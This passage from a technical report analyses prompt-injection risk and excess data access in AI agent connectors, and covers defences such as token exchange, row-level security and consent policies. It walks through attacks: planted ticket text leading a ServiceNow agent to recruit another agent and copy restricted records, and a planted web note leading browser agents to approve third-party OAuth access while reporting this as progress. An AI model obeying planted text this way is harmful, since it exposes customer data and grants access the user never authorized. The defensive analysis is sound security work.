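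This is also why a vendor's 99% block rate needs to be accompanied by results from testers who adapt to the filter. Blocking 99% of a fixed set of known attacks shows that the filter recognizes those attacks, but someone who has studied it will avoid them. A useful test would report how often adaptive testers succeed after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same wording, in which case the second adds little. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses were independent.

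The model's own judgement has similar limits, as the reworded requests to Cursor and Tenable's travel agent showed. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a post by Salesforce researchers about a guard for conversations between agents, begins with a test in which an AI called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing. One anecdote can't establish a failure rate, but a model could not have repeated those balances if it had never received them.

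Filters also flag genuine leads by mistake. If a company received 10,000 genuine leads and ten hostile ones in a year, a filter that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine leads would flag about 110 leads, roughly 100 of them from real prospects. A sales department won't tolerate automatically deleting that many real prospects, so somebody has to read the flagged leads, and a reviewer who finds that ten in eleven are harmless may soon stop reading carefully.

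None of this makes filters useless. They stop copied attacks from people who won't put in the effort to invent new ones, and every attack they catch can warn the company. How much the warning is worth depends on whether anyone acts on it. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt passes, and $d$ the chance that a caught attempt leads the company to shut the attacker out before the next one. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds with probability

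$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $d = 0.5$, this probability is about 2%, compared with 63% over 100 attempts when nobody responds. It rises to about 9% if the company acts on only one caught attempt in ten. These figures again assume independent attempts. Shutting out an anonymous visitor may mean disconnecting the form from the agent for a while, inconveniencing the company somewhat.

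A company can reasonably use a filter as an alarm that also stops the clumsier attacks. It shouldn't give an agent access to more records because the filter scored well, since an attacker who gets one wording past the filter can then reach every record the agent can.

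## 2025 and 2026: why connectors can often read more than their users

In several of the attacks described above, the agent had more access than the person using it, and far more than the task needed.

Suppose a company's CRM connector can read 200,000 customer records. A support employee may open 400 of them and asks the assistant about one. Let $C$ be the records the connector can read, $U$ those the user can read, and $T$ those the task needs. Excess access is what the connector can read minus what the user can read:

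$$|C \setminus U| = 200{,}000 - 400 = 199{,}600.$$

The excess over the task is slightly larger:

$$|C \setminus T| = 200{,}000 - 1 = 199{,}999.$$

Subtracting the totals works only because the connector can read all 400 of the employee's records. If it could read only 350 of them, there would be 199,650 records that the connector could read and the employee could not.

The two figures are almost the same, but bringing each to zero takes a different change. If the connector used the employee's own permissions, the excess over the user would fall to zero and the excess over the task to 399. Only the 199,600 records beyond the user's permissions meet the formal condition for a confused deputy, but the other 399 would remain exposed to planted text.

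For a live tool call, three limits together determine what the connector can read. Let $A$ be the records its account may open, $S$ the records its OAuth scopes cover, and $F$ the records its tools can fetch. Then

$$C = A \cap S \cap F.$$

A permissive setting in one of these does little harm if another is strict. But only $A$ and $S$ limit what a thief with the token can access.

### Accounts that have to serve everyone

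A shared service account needs enough access for every employee who uses the connector. If 500 employees each look after 400 different customers, the account has to be able to read 200,000 records. A company can therefore arrive at the figures above without anyone granting access carelessly. Each employee can then use the assistant to reach 199,600 records they aren't allowed to see, unless something checks who is asking.

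An agent that runs on its maker's credentials has a similar problem. The maker signs in to the CRM once and saves the connection, and everyone who later uses the agent has the maker's access. The maker may be a sales manager who can open most of the CRM. The maker may not notice the mistake in testing, because the agent shows them only records they are allowed to see. Zenity's Copilot Studio replica used a stored Salesforce connection, so a stranger's email could make the agent fetch customer records.

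MCP servers can work the same way. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud service that sign in once, at startup, with a high-privilege credential. Every later call uses that credential, whoever makes it.

These cases show how the excess arises, but they don't show how many companies run their connectors on shared or maker accounts.

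### Scopes that cover a whole kind of record

An OAuth scope usually permits a kind of operation on a kind of data, such as reading contacts, and rarely limits access to one customer. A scope for reading customer records therefore covers all 200,000 in the example, although the employee asked about one.

A coarse scope lets a connector read more than its task requires. If the connector uses the user's personal token, it still can't read anything the user can't, but if it uses a service account that can open everything, it can.

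*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists excessive permissions, where tools request broader access than they need, among 38 threats to MCP systems. The catalogue includes only threats that someone has carried out in a laboratory or in production, so the entry is evidence that the problem exists but not that it is common.

A connector that runs on the employee's own computer may have no scopes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* that local MCP servers typically run with little isolation from the rest of the machine. A plugin installed to query one service may therefore also be able to read the user's private files.

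Li and colleagues scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP plugins for functions that use sensitive resources:

- Network functions appeared in 1,438 plugins (56%).
- System functions, such as those that start other programs, appeared in 1,237 (48%).
- File functions appeared in 613 (24%).
- Memory functions appeared in 25 (1%).

The scan shows what a plugin's code can do, but not which data the plugin reaches or whether it needs those capabilities. For example, a plugin for an online CRM has to make network requests, so being in the first group doesn't show that it has capabilities it doesn't need.

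The paper's own figures contradict its conclusion that less popular plugins tend to be more dangerous. It reports 1,837 "API calls" from plugins with ten or fewer stars, which GitHub users give to projects as a mark of approval. The totals for all the popularity groups sum to 2,562, the number of plugins in the study, so 1,837 must be the number of plugins in that group. System functions appeared in 45% of them, compared with 91% (43 of 47) of the plugins with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. The popular plugins may contain more code, but a company can't treat popularity as a sign that a plugin's access is restricted.

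### Search indexes that lose the permissions

The software that builds a search index has to read everything anyone might later search for, so a company gives it an account that can open all 200,000 records. The software then copies their text.

Copying the permissions is harder, because access to a CRM record may depend on its owner, the employee's role and team, and any exceptions that colleagues have added. Whoever builds the index has to turn those rules into a filter and apply it to every search. Without the filter, each employee can search all 200,000 records, even if the CRM would show them only 400.

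A filter can also become outdated. If an employee changes teams on Monday and the index updates its permissions on Sunday, the employee can search the old team's records for six more days. If the update fails, that access can continue indefinitely, and the employee may never notice because the search still works.

Connectors don't have to read more than their users can, since Slack and Microsoft both said that their assistants' searches applied the requesting user's permissions. None of the studies in this section counted how many indexes fail to do this.

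The nearest figure comes from PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*. PromptArmor reviewed the 7,517 tools of 487 connectors for Anthropic's assistant Claude and judged that 386 tools probably passed requests to a second AI service. It classed 85 of those as search by meaning or RAG. Those 85 tools may use such indexes, but PromptArmor did not test whether any returned records the user was not allowed to see.

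### Servers that don't check who is calling

The calculation above was for an employee with access to 400 records. If a connector doesn't identify its callers, the caller may be a stranger with no right to read any records, and the excess is then everything the connector can read.

Huang and colleagues call one version of this "caller identity confusion". An employee signs in through an MCP server, which stores the authorization and reuses it for later calls. If a second program can reach the same server, its calls run with the employee's authorization too. An attacker using that program doesn't need to steal a token, because the server attaches it. MCP lets servers reuse an authorization this way but doesn't specify how developers should tie it to one caller.

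To find out how common the fault was, Huang and colleagues built software that follows each tool call through a server's code and checks whether the server authorizes that particular call before doing anything sensitive. Where the code was unclear, the software ran the server and tried the call. In a manual check of 100 projects, its authorization analysis missed 8–10% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 4–5%.

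The researchers judged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) insecure. But they classed only about 5,400 servers as either secure or insecure in their breakdown, and they judged 53% of those insecure.

The paper's main argument is about servers that authorize once and then reuse the result, but the breakdown puts only about 240 servers in that category. Roughly 1,280 made no check at all, and about 1,640 made checks that were incomplete or relied on information held in memory (some servers fell into more than one group). Reused authorization may explain part of the last group, but the figures don't show how much.

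The study examined published code, not companies' installations, so it would count a server as insecure even if the server ran on one person's laptop and only that person's assistant could reach it. The 46.4% is therefore the proportion of servers that would be unsafe to share, not the proportion that strangers can use.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied servers running on the public internet. They found candidates with search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacted each one to confirm that it answered as an MCP server. Of 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.6%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 used OAuth.

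Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a CRM server that a company had intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it, whether or not they were entitled to the data, could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't report how many open servers they examined, so this case can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are.

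They tested 119 of the OAuth servers more closely. Every one had at least one flaw. The researchers counted 325 flaws in all, although their figures for the nine types add up to 335. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in how they let new programs register. An attacker could register a program with the attacker's own return address and send an employee a link to approve it. If the employee approved, the server would send the attacker a code that could be exchanged for a token to the employee's account.

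These results concern who can get in, not how much a connector can read. The sample was also far from random, so the results don't show that every OAuth-protected MCP server has such a flaw. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that allowed automatic registration, then removed duplicates and any servers they couldn't test. The servers they couldn't test included 316 behind strict corporate access controls, which may well have been better protected.

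### Agents that recruit stronger agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT problems, support tickets and other requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents with narrow jobs, and an agent that can't finish a task alone can call others. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security vendor, had found a way to exploit this feature.

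Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One categorized tickets about IT incidents, and the other could read, create and update records. He then set up an ordinary user account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions.

When the administrator asked the first agent to categorize the ticket, the planted text led it to recruit the second agent. The second agent opened a ticket that the ordinary user was not allowed to read and copied it into that user's own ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same method to email records out and to make an attacker's account an administrator.

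AppOmni attributes the attack to three default settings. The available language models could discover other agents, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that shared a chat channel into one team and marked every newly published agent as discoverable. Customers often didn't realize their agents were on a team.

The agents worked with the administrator's permissions, so they had no more access than their user. But working as a team gave the first agent even more access than its task required. It only had to read a ticket to categorize it, but it could also use every tool that its teammates had. A security reviewer who looked at that agent alone would probably have considered it harmless.

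ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello argued that customers should have to switch it on themselves.

He also told AdExchanger that the only fix was to involve a human. This seems too strong, because his own write-up recommends putting agents on separate teams, which limits the agents an attacker can enlist through planted text. AppOmni announced a product for detecting such attacks on the same day as the finding, so it had an interest in the publicity, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

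### BodySnatcher: a stranger acts as the administrator

In Costello's second ServiceNow finding, which he named BodySnatcher, the system failed to identify the caller and an agent had too much power. ServiceNow lets outside chat programs, such as Slack, pass messages to its chatbot. Each connection has a secret that identifies the outside program and a rule that determines which ServiceNow account belongs to the person typing.

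ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for connections intended for AI agents, and it matched those connections to users by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret could act as any employee whose email address they knew, without a password or a phone code.

According to AppOmni, impersonation alone did little damage, partly because the chatbot sent its replies to an address the attacker didn't control. The serious damage came from a built-in ServiceNow agent that could create records in any table. Acting as an administrator, Costello had the agent create a new account and give it administrator rights.

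The agent did ask for confirmation first, but it asked the supposed administrator, and Costello sent the approval without seeing the question. A confirmation step protects an employee from planted text only if that employee answers it.

The attack worked as long as the agent was active, even if the company hadn't deployed it in any chat channel. This made the agent a risk much like Klue's forgotten GitHub token.

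AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the agent. Customers who hosted the software themselves had to install an update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and classes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2026.

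ServiceNow's different responses to the two findings are partly defensible, since no customer wants strangers impersonating its administrators but some want their agents to cooperate. That demand is a good reason to offer agent discovery but a weaker reason to turn it on by default, because customers who don't know that their agents share a team can't have weighed the risk.

### Tools that arrive after approval

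A vendor can change a connector's tools after a company has reviewed and approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors for the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June. It reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed and that vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Vendors also requested 86 new OAuth scopes, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools that could write.

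Dropbox's connector changed in several ways at once:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| OAuth scopes | 0 | 8 |

PromptArmor says that such changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent. Users ordinarily have to approve new scopes, since an existing token doesn't gain scopes that nobody granted. But a new tool can work immediately if the old scopes already cover it. Suppose a connector's first tools read only support cases, while its scopes also allow it to read contacts. The company sees a connector for support cases until the vendor adds a tool that uses the existing permission to read contacts.

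The number of new tools is a poor measure of excess access, because some may return the same data in a more convenient form and others may only write data. More scopes don't necessarily mean more access either, since a vendor might replace one broad scope with several narrow ones.

PromptArmor sells connector monitoring and explains little about its method. Its charts show 1,442 connectors at the start and 2,468 at the end, both fewer than the 2,517 it describes as already live. The 37% figure is therefore uncertain. The changes to named connectors, such as Dropbox's, are stronger evidence because anyone with records of the earlier version can check them.

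A colleague can also change a tool that the assistant uses. In an undated test of Salesforce's older Einstein Copilot, Zenity used an account that could not edit the assistant but could edit a flow, which is an automated sequence of steps. An administrator had connected this flow to the assistant to list recent customer accounts. Zenity added a step that sent a customer a phishing email from the address of whoever asked for the list. The user still received the expected list and had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

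### Which causes researchers have measured

| Cause | Excess it can create | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or maker accounts | Over the user and the task | Individual cases, including Slack and Amazon servers |
| Coarse scopes | Over the task; also over the user with a shared account | The mechanism and a catalogue entry; Li and colleagues counted functions in code, not scopes |
| Indexes without permissions | Over the user and the task | The mechanism only |
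| Callers not identified | Over the user and the task | Measured in the code of 6,137 servers and on 7,973 live servers |
| Recruited agents | Over the task | AppOmni's tests on ServiceNow |
| Tools added later | Over the task | Measured as 1,686 new tools, not as additional data |

Researchers have measured faults visible from outside a company, in published code, public servers and connector directories. None of these studies measured excess access, because that would require comparing a connector's permissions with those of the employees who use it. A company has both sets of permissions, so it can make this comparison record by record for its own connectors.

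### Why companies grant so much access

Connectors can often read more than their users partly because narrower access takes more work to set up. If 500 employees use 20 connectors through personal accounts, they may need as many as 10,000 sign-ins. With shared accounts, an administrator completes 20. Administrators also learn about overly narrow permissions sooner, because something breaks and an employee complains the same day, while overly broad permissions may cause no visible problem until someone steals the data.

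Developers have similar incentives. MCP did not require authentication for remote servers when it launched in November 2024. Its March 2025 revision required OAuth, and two more revisions that year changed the rules again. Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented only enough to make clients and servers work together. Automatic registration is popular because developers would struggle to register every desktop application and coding tool by hand.

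Background jobs create a different problem. When an agent checks for overdue cases every night, or starts when an email arrives, no user is present whose permissions it can use. The company could run it under one employee's account, but the job might stop working when that person leaves.

MCP servers have a similar problem even when a user is present, because they can't rely on a language model to pass on the user's identity with each call. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason developers store a single sign-in and reuse it.

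Broad access is sometimes justified for a background job. A nightly check of every customer, for example, may need all 200,000 records. But if the company uses the same account the next morning to answer an employee's question about one customer, the account can read far more than the question requires. Using separate accounts for the two jobs would avoid this, but the administrator would then have another account to maintain.

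A service's narrowest scope may also be permission to read all data of a certain type, which forces the company to choose between a broad grant and no connector. None of the studies above counted how many services have this limitation. Even when narrower scopes exist, the connector's vendor usually decides which ones to request, and the employee must accept or refuse them all together. A company that wants a lookup to return only one customer's record may therefore have to enforce that limit outside the OAuth grant.

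## 2025 and 2026: limiting what a retrieval call can return

A retrieval call should return only records that the connector, the user and the task all permit. Let $C$, $U$ and $T$ again be the records the connector can read, those the user can read and those the task needs, and let $R$ be the records a retrieval call returns. The target is

$$R \subseteq C \cap U \cap T.$$

When the support employee asks about one customer, $C$ has 200,000 records, $U$ has 400, and the intersection has one. If the employee asks about a customer outside the 400, the intersection is empty and the call should return nothing.

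Slack and Microsoft promise that an assistant sees only what its user may view, which covers $U$ but not $T$. Designs that enforce $U$ are older and more dependable than designs that enforce $T$ because the CRM already stores who may open which record. The task exists only as a sentence in a chat, so software has to turn that sentence into a list of permitted records before it can enforce $T$.

### Carrying the employee's identity to the CRM

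A connector on a shared service account can read 199,600 records that the employee can't. The CRM could refuse to return them if it knew who was asking. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (a standard also known as RFC 8693), define how a program can trade one token for another that carries this information:

1. The employee signs in, and the assistant receives a token that names the employee.
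2. The assistant sends this token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It adds a token that identifies the assistant itself and states which service and scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server checks whether this assistant may act for this employee at that service.
4. It issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
5. The CRM receives the new token and applies the employee's permissions.

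The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the employee. The CRM then can't distinguish the assistant from the employee. If the token identifies both, the CRM can log which of them made a request and give the assistant less access than the employee. For example, it might let employees export their customer lists but refuse the same request from an assistant.

In the example, this removes the whole excess over the user, though not the employee's other 399 records.

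*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, addresses a different risk, that a service receiving a bearer token might use it at another service that accepts the same token. The standard adds a parameter in which a program names the service it wants a token for, and the authorization server can then issue a token that is valid only there. This prevents someone who steals a calendar connector's token from using it on the CRM. It doesn't reduce excess access within a service, since a token bound to the CRM can still open 200,000 records. It also would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because they used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

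### What MCP now requires

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), took effect on 28 July 2026. When an assistant requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other recipient. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from forwarding the tokens they receive. If a server calls a CRM, it needs a separate token from the CRM's authorization server.

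That rule requires a second token, but the token doesn't have to belong to the employee. An MCP server can check the employee's token correctly and then query the CRM with a service account that can open everything. The 199,600 records are then protected only by whatever checks the server's developer has written. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes a similar division of work, in which the authorization server establishes who someone is and what they were granted, and the MCP server enforces the scopes and its own local policy.

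Authorization also remains optional in MCP, and programs that run on the employee's own computer take their credentials from the local environment instead. Binding a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it, and the assistant has no standard way to confirm that the token was bound. WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, reports that developers still widely omit the parameter that names the server, although MCP has required it since June 2025.

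The rules on scopes say an assistant should request only the scopes it needs, but they also let its permissions accumulate. When a token is insufficient, the server can list the missing scopes, and the assistant then requests them together with those it already had, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. If an employee's assistant reads cases in the morning, looks up contacts at noon and edits a deal in the afternoon, its token covers all three activities by evening, and an instruction planted in a case can use any of those permissions. Requesting a fresh, narrow token for each task would prevent this but require more approval prompts.

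In its announcement of the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists six changes to authorization, including how a program registers and how it confirms which authorization server has answered. None of them reduces the number of records that a permitted call returns. The revision also deprecates automatic registration, where Zhou and colleagues found their most common flaw, although servers may keep it for compatibility.

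### Cross App Access

Personal tokens are more work than a shared account because they require separate sign-ins. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that Okta offers as Cross App Access, removes most of these sign-ins.

The employee signs in once through the identity provider that already handles the company's sign-ins. When the assistant needs a connector, it asks the identity provider for a short-lived signed statement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the statement says that this user may reach this MCP server through this client. The assistant then trades the statement for an access token at the authorization server that the MCP server trusts. Archestra, which sells software that sits between assistants and MCP servers, explains that the assistant gets the signed statement through token exchange.

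Once an administrator approves a server, every employee's assistant can connect to it without a consent screen. WorkOS reports that the extension became stable in June 2026 and that Anthropic has built it into Claude. The companies that WorkOS says accepted it at launch are Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, none of which is mainly a CRM company.

Cross App Access exposes the same 400 records as any other personal token, because the identity provider controls who can reach a server, not which records the server returns. It helps by removing a reason to use shared accounts and by giving the company one place to cut off an employee's or an assistant's access.

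The signed statement is defined in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also published both OAuth standards above. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would standardize how a token distinguishes the registered application, the person who authorized it and the agent that is acting. According to this draft, existing systems represent the agent inconsistently, and companies have to rely on private conventions. Until that changes, a CRM that gives agents less access than people may have to recognize each vendor's agents in a different way.

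### Rules enforced at the data

With row-level security, the database adds a condition to every query, such as "only customers assigned to this employee". The model's query for all customers then returns 400 rows instead of 200,000.

The condition requires the employee's identity. If the connector uses a shared account, its code has to take that identity from the sign-in session and set it for each query. If the model supplies the identity as a parameter, planted text can cause it to supply a different one. Some accounts are exempt from the rules, as `service_role` was in the Supabase case.

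Field-level rules limit which columns a tool can return. If each customer record has 50 fields, the employee's 400 records hold 20,000 values, while a tool that returns one customer's name, plan and case status discloses three. A similar rule for the fields a tool can change would have let the customers of Tenable's travel agent change their dates but not their prices. Support work limits how far these rules can go, because a tool that has to explain open cases needs the case comments, which often contain the reason a case is still open, and customers paste their keys into the same comments.

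The form of the query also affects what a call can return. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* lists running queries in Salesforce's own query language among the things a CRM connector can do. With such a tool, only the account and its scopes limit what the model can fetch. With a fixed query, the developer writes the form in advance, such as "open cases for customer $x$", and the model supplies only $x$.

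The model can still try one $x$ after another, as Tenable's travel agent did. A row-level rule limits $x$ to the employee's 400 customers. The application can limit it further by supplying $x$ itself. When the employee opens a customer's page, the tool uses that page's customer number, which the model can't change. The tool can then reach only that customer's record, which is the goal. This is somewhat less convenient for the employee, who has to select both customers to compare them.

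Caps on rows are easier to add but weaker. With a cap of $k$ rows per call, an attacker who gets the agent to make $n$ calls can obtain up to

$$\min(kn, |C|)$$

records. At ten rows per call, 40 calls are enough for the employee's 400 records, and an agent can make 40 calls in minutes. A daily limit on distinct records does more. At 20 a day, copying all 400 would take 20 days, which gives someone a reasonable chance of noticing.

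The CRM has to enforce the cap itself, because an attacker who has stolen the token doesn't go through the connector. Even a strict cap does little to protect credentials, since the attacker may want only a single key.

If the service offers no suitable rule, a company can put a filter between the service and the application. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) built one that runs on the user's phone or computer. It holds the broad token, fetches the data and passes on only the part that the application declared it needs. They first examined 62 applications that used Google's OAuth services and judged that 50 (81%) asked for more data than their tasks required. They inferred those needs from the applications' descriptions, so the percentage depends partly on their judgement. The broad token still exists, but the filter keeps it on the user's device instead of the application's servers,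 so a break-in at the application's maker would no longer expose it.

### Filtering a search index

Search software can apply the user's permissions to an index before ranking the documents or afterwards.

Filtering afterwards is simpler. The software finds the ten passages closest to the question, removes those the user may not read and gives the rest to the model. Suppose the user may read a fraction $p$ of the documents, and that this is independent of relevance. Of the top $k$ passages, an average of $kp$ survive. With $k = 10$ and $p = 0.05$, that is

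$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5.$$

The chance that none of the ten passages is kept is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about six questions in ten get no material. The software would have to retrieve 200 passages to keep ten on average, and around 310 to have a 95% chance of keeping at least ten.

The support employee fares worse, because they can read only 400 of the 200,000 records, or 0.2%. If each record were one passage, the top ten would contain 0.02 readable records on average, or one for every 50 questions. This estimate assumes that how closely a record matches the question is unrelated to whether the employee can read it. That assumption is pessimistic here, since employees mostly ask about their own customers and more of the closest records will be theirs. It is more accurate for someone looking through other teams' files.

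Filtering results after the search doesn't leak text as long as it happens before the model receives them, but it can leave the assistant without an answer. A developer who gets complaints about this may loosen the filter. Telling the user that seven results are hidden can also reveal something, for example if they asked whether the company is planning layoffs.

Filtering first restricts the search to documents the user may read and ranks only those, so the user gets ten passages whenever ten readable ones exist. The index must store each passage's permissions, including the groups and exceptions that grant access. Filtering first can also slow the search. Indexes that search by meaning often find near matches by moving from one similar passage to the next, and a filter that excludes 95% of the passages interrupts that path. For access control, filtering first is still usually better, because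 nobody has a reason to weaken the filter.

Either filter is only as current as its copy of the permissions. If someone loses access at a random moment and the index refreshes every $\tau$ days, the old permission stays in effect for $\tau/2$ days on average and $\tau$ at most. The average is three and a half days with a weekly refresh and half an hour with an hourly one.

A company can close most of that gap by checking permissions twice. The index first filters records using its stored permissions, and the software then checks in the CRM whether the user may still open the ten records found. Ten checks per question add little work. Revocations then take effect at once. Newly granted permissions may not work until the next refresh, but that delay is safer than a delay in revoking access.

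The second check covers only the record, so the assistant could still return copied text containing a password that someone has since deleted from the page. Fetching the current text from the source prevents this.

### Limits for a single task

A personal token and a good filter still leave the employee's other 399 records. Removing these requires a rule about the present task.

One approach checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) lists a system called Progent as an example. For the support question, such a policy might allow a case search only for the customer in question and block any tool that sends email. Planted text might still cause the model to request another customer's cases, but the call would fail.

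The policy has to cover the values in a call as well as the name of the tool. Hossen cites an audit of agent frameworks which found that, by default, they control which tools an agent can use but don't authorize the values it passes to them. An agent allowed to search cases can therefore search anyone's cases.

Limiting retrieval to one customer's record also makes some planted instructions much less useful to an attacker. If a customer hides instructions in a support case and the assistant can retrieve only that customer's record, a successful injection mostly returns the customer's own data, though it would still expose the company's internal notes about them.

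#### Scoped consent

Employees are unlikely to write these policies themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the approvals that users already give. Most assistants offer "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole tool, so an employee who permits a file search in one folder may have permitted it everywhere.

Their software, ConLeash, sits between the assistant and its MCP servers. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does. If $\varphi$ is that description and $\varphi'$ is something the user has already allowed, the call proceeds without a prompt when

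$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi',$$

meaning that $\varphi$ is no broader than $\varphi'$ in any of the four. Otherwise the user sees choices of different breadth, such as this file, this folder or the whole project, and the choice becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also state prohibitions in plain language, which no later approval overrides.

The researchers replayed 50 working sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, of which 291 went beyond what the user had authorized. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%). An "always allow" setting caught none, and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides when to ask, caught six.

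That comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls by their own definition of a boundary. "Always allow" was by design unable to catch any boundary crossings, and the researchers acknowledge that Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not departures from earlier consent. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, but the replay shows how much a tool-level approval can cover.

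Before a 16-person study of ConLeash, 13 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary interface, but each lasting permission in ConLeash had a boundary. Reducing prompts usually means widening access, so the result is encouraging, though the group was small.

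ConLeash's decision rules are fixed code, but they rely on a language model's description of each call, so a wrong description leads to a wrong decision. In the researchers' own benchmark, ConLeash blocked 86% of the single-server sessions that broke a stated prohibition and 74% of those that used several servers. It could not enforce a prohibition on inviting outsiders to calendar events, because its policy language couldn't distinguish internal addresses from external ones. The language model took 4.69 seconds per call, while the rules took 8.2 milliseconds. The researchers expect that preparing the descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay.

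#### Administrators' switches

Administrators already have coarser controls. According to PromptArmor, Claude's administrators can set each tool to always allow, ask for approval or block. ChatGPT's administrators can make a connector read-only and decide in advance what happens to actions its vendor adds later. Blocking new actions by default would have kept Dropbox's 16 additional tools off until someone reviewed them.

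These switches apply to whole tools, not to individual records. A CRM connector limited to reading can still read the records of all 200,000 customers if its account has access to them. PromptArmor also warns that a search tool labeled "read-only" can still leak data through its queries.

### What an attacker can reach under each design

An attacker who plants text can reach records only through the assistant's tools, while a thief who has the credential can bypass them. The table gives the number of customer records each could reach in the example, assuming the OAuth scopes cover all customers unless stated otherwise.

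| Design | Planted text | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account, free-form queries | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Shared account, with the connector checking the employee's permissions | 400 | 200,000 |
| Employee's own delegated token | 400 | 400 |
| Employee's token, with the application supplying the customer number | 1 | 400 |
| Token valid for one customer only | 1 | 1 |

The second design looks as good as the third when tested through the assistant, and the difference shows only after a theft like the one at Drift.

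The last design needs a CRM that can issue such a token. Li, Tian and Jin mention Rich Authorization Requests, a proposed OAuth extension for requesting more detailed permissions from services. They consider it hard to put into practice because each service has to change its interface without breaking the applications that already use it.

### When the agent grants the access itself

All these limits apply to connectors a company has already approved. An agent that operates a web browser can approve a new one, because it works in the employee's signed-in session and can click the approval button on a consent screen. The new connector then receives its own token.

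Hossen tested this with a browser agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access approval as a step needed before the work could continue. The agent followed a link to a consent page on another site, approved a third party's access to the account and reported this to the user as progress. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

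Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, it never attempted an unauthorized action. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding an instruction that only the user's task could authorize a grant reduced completions on one scenario to seven in ten runs. With the same instruction, the agent completed the action in only one in ten runs on a version of the pages that labelled the parties and used familiar OAuth wording, so a test on those pages would have made the instruction look much more effective than it was.

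Hossen proposes a check at the service that records the approval. Before the agent starts, the service receives the set $E$ of grants named in the task, and it accepts a request $q$ only if $q \in E$. If the task is to summarize a page, $E$ is empty, so the service accepts no requests.

With the check in place, the agent followed the note as before, sending at least one unauthorized request in each of the 70 runs. The service refused all 103 of these requests. The layout of the consent page also varied in 30 of those runs, with the same result. The service accepted the grant in all 73 runs where it was part of the user's task.

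The precision of $E$ mattered. When the task named one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the check rejected it. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two accounts in all eight runs. A rule that named only the application would have let the wrong approvals through.

The perfect score shows that the service enforced a correct $E$, which is easier than deriving $E$ from the task. The software that derived it recognized only two forms of request and treated all others as authorizing nothing. Hossen also ran the service and gave it $E$ directly. An outside service would need to know that an agent was controlling the session and to receive $E$ through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company whose agents use its own applications controls both the agent and the service, so it could build this now.

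The 73 successes don't establish a general rate either. An earlier OpenAI model completed the approval in four of ten runs, and so did Claude Haiku 4.5 when the note was less direct and less prominent.

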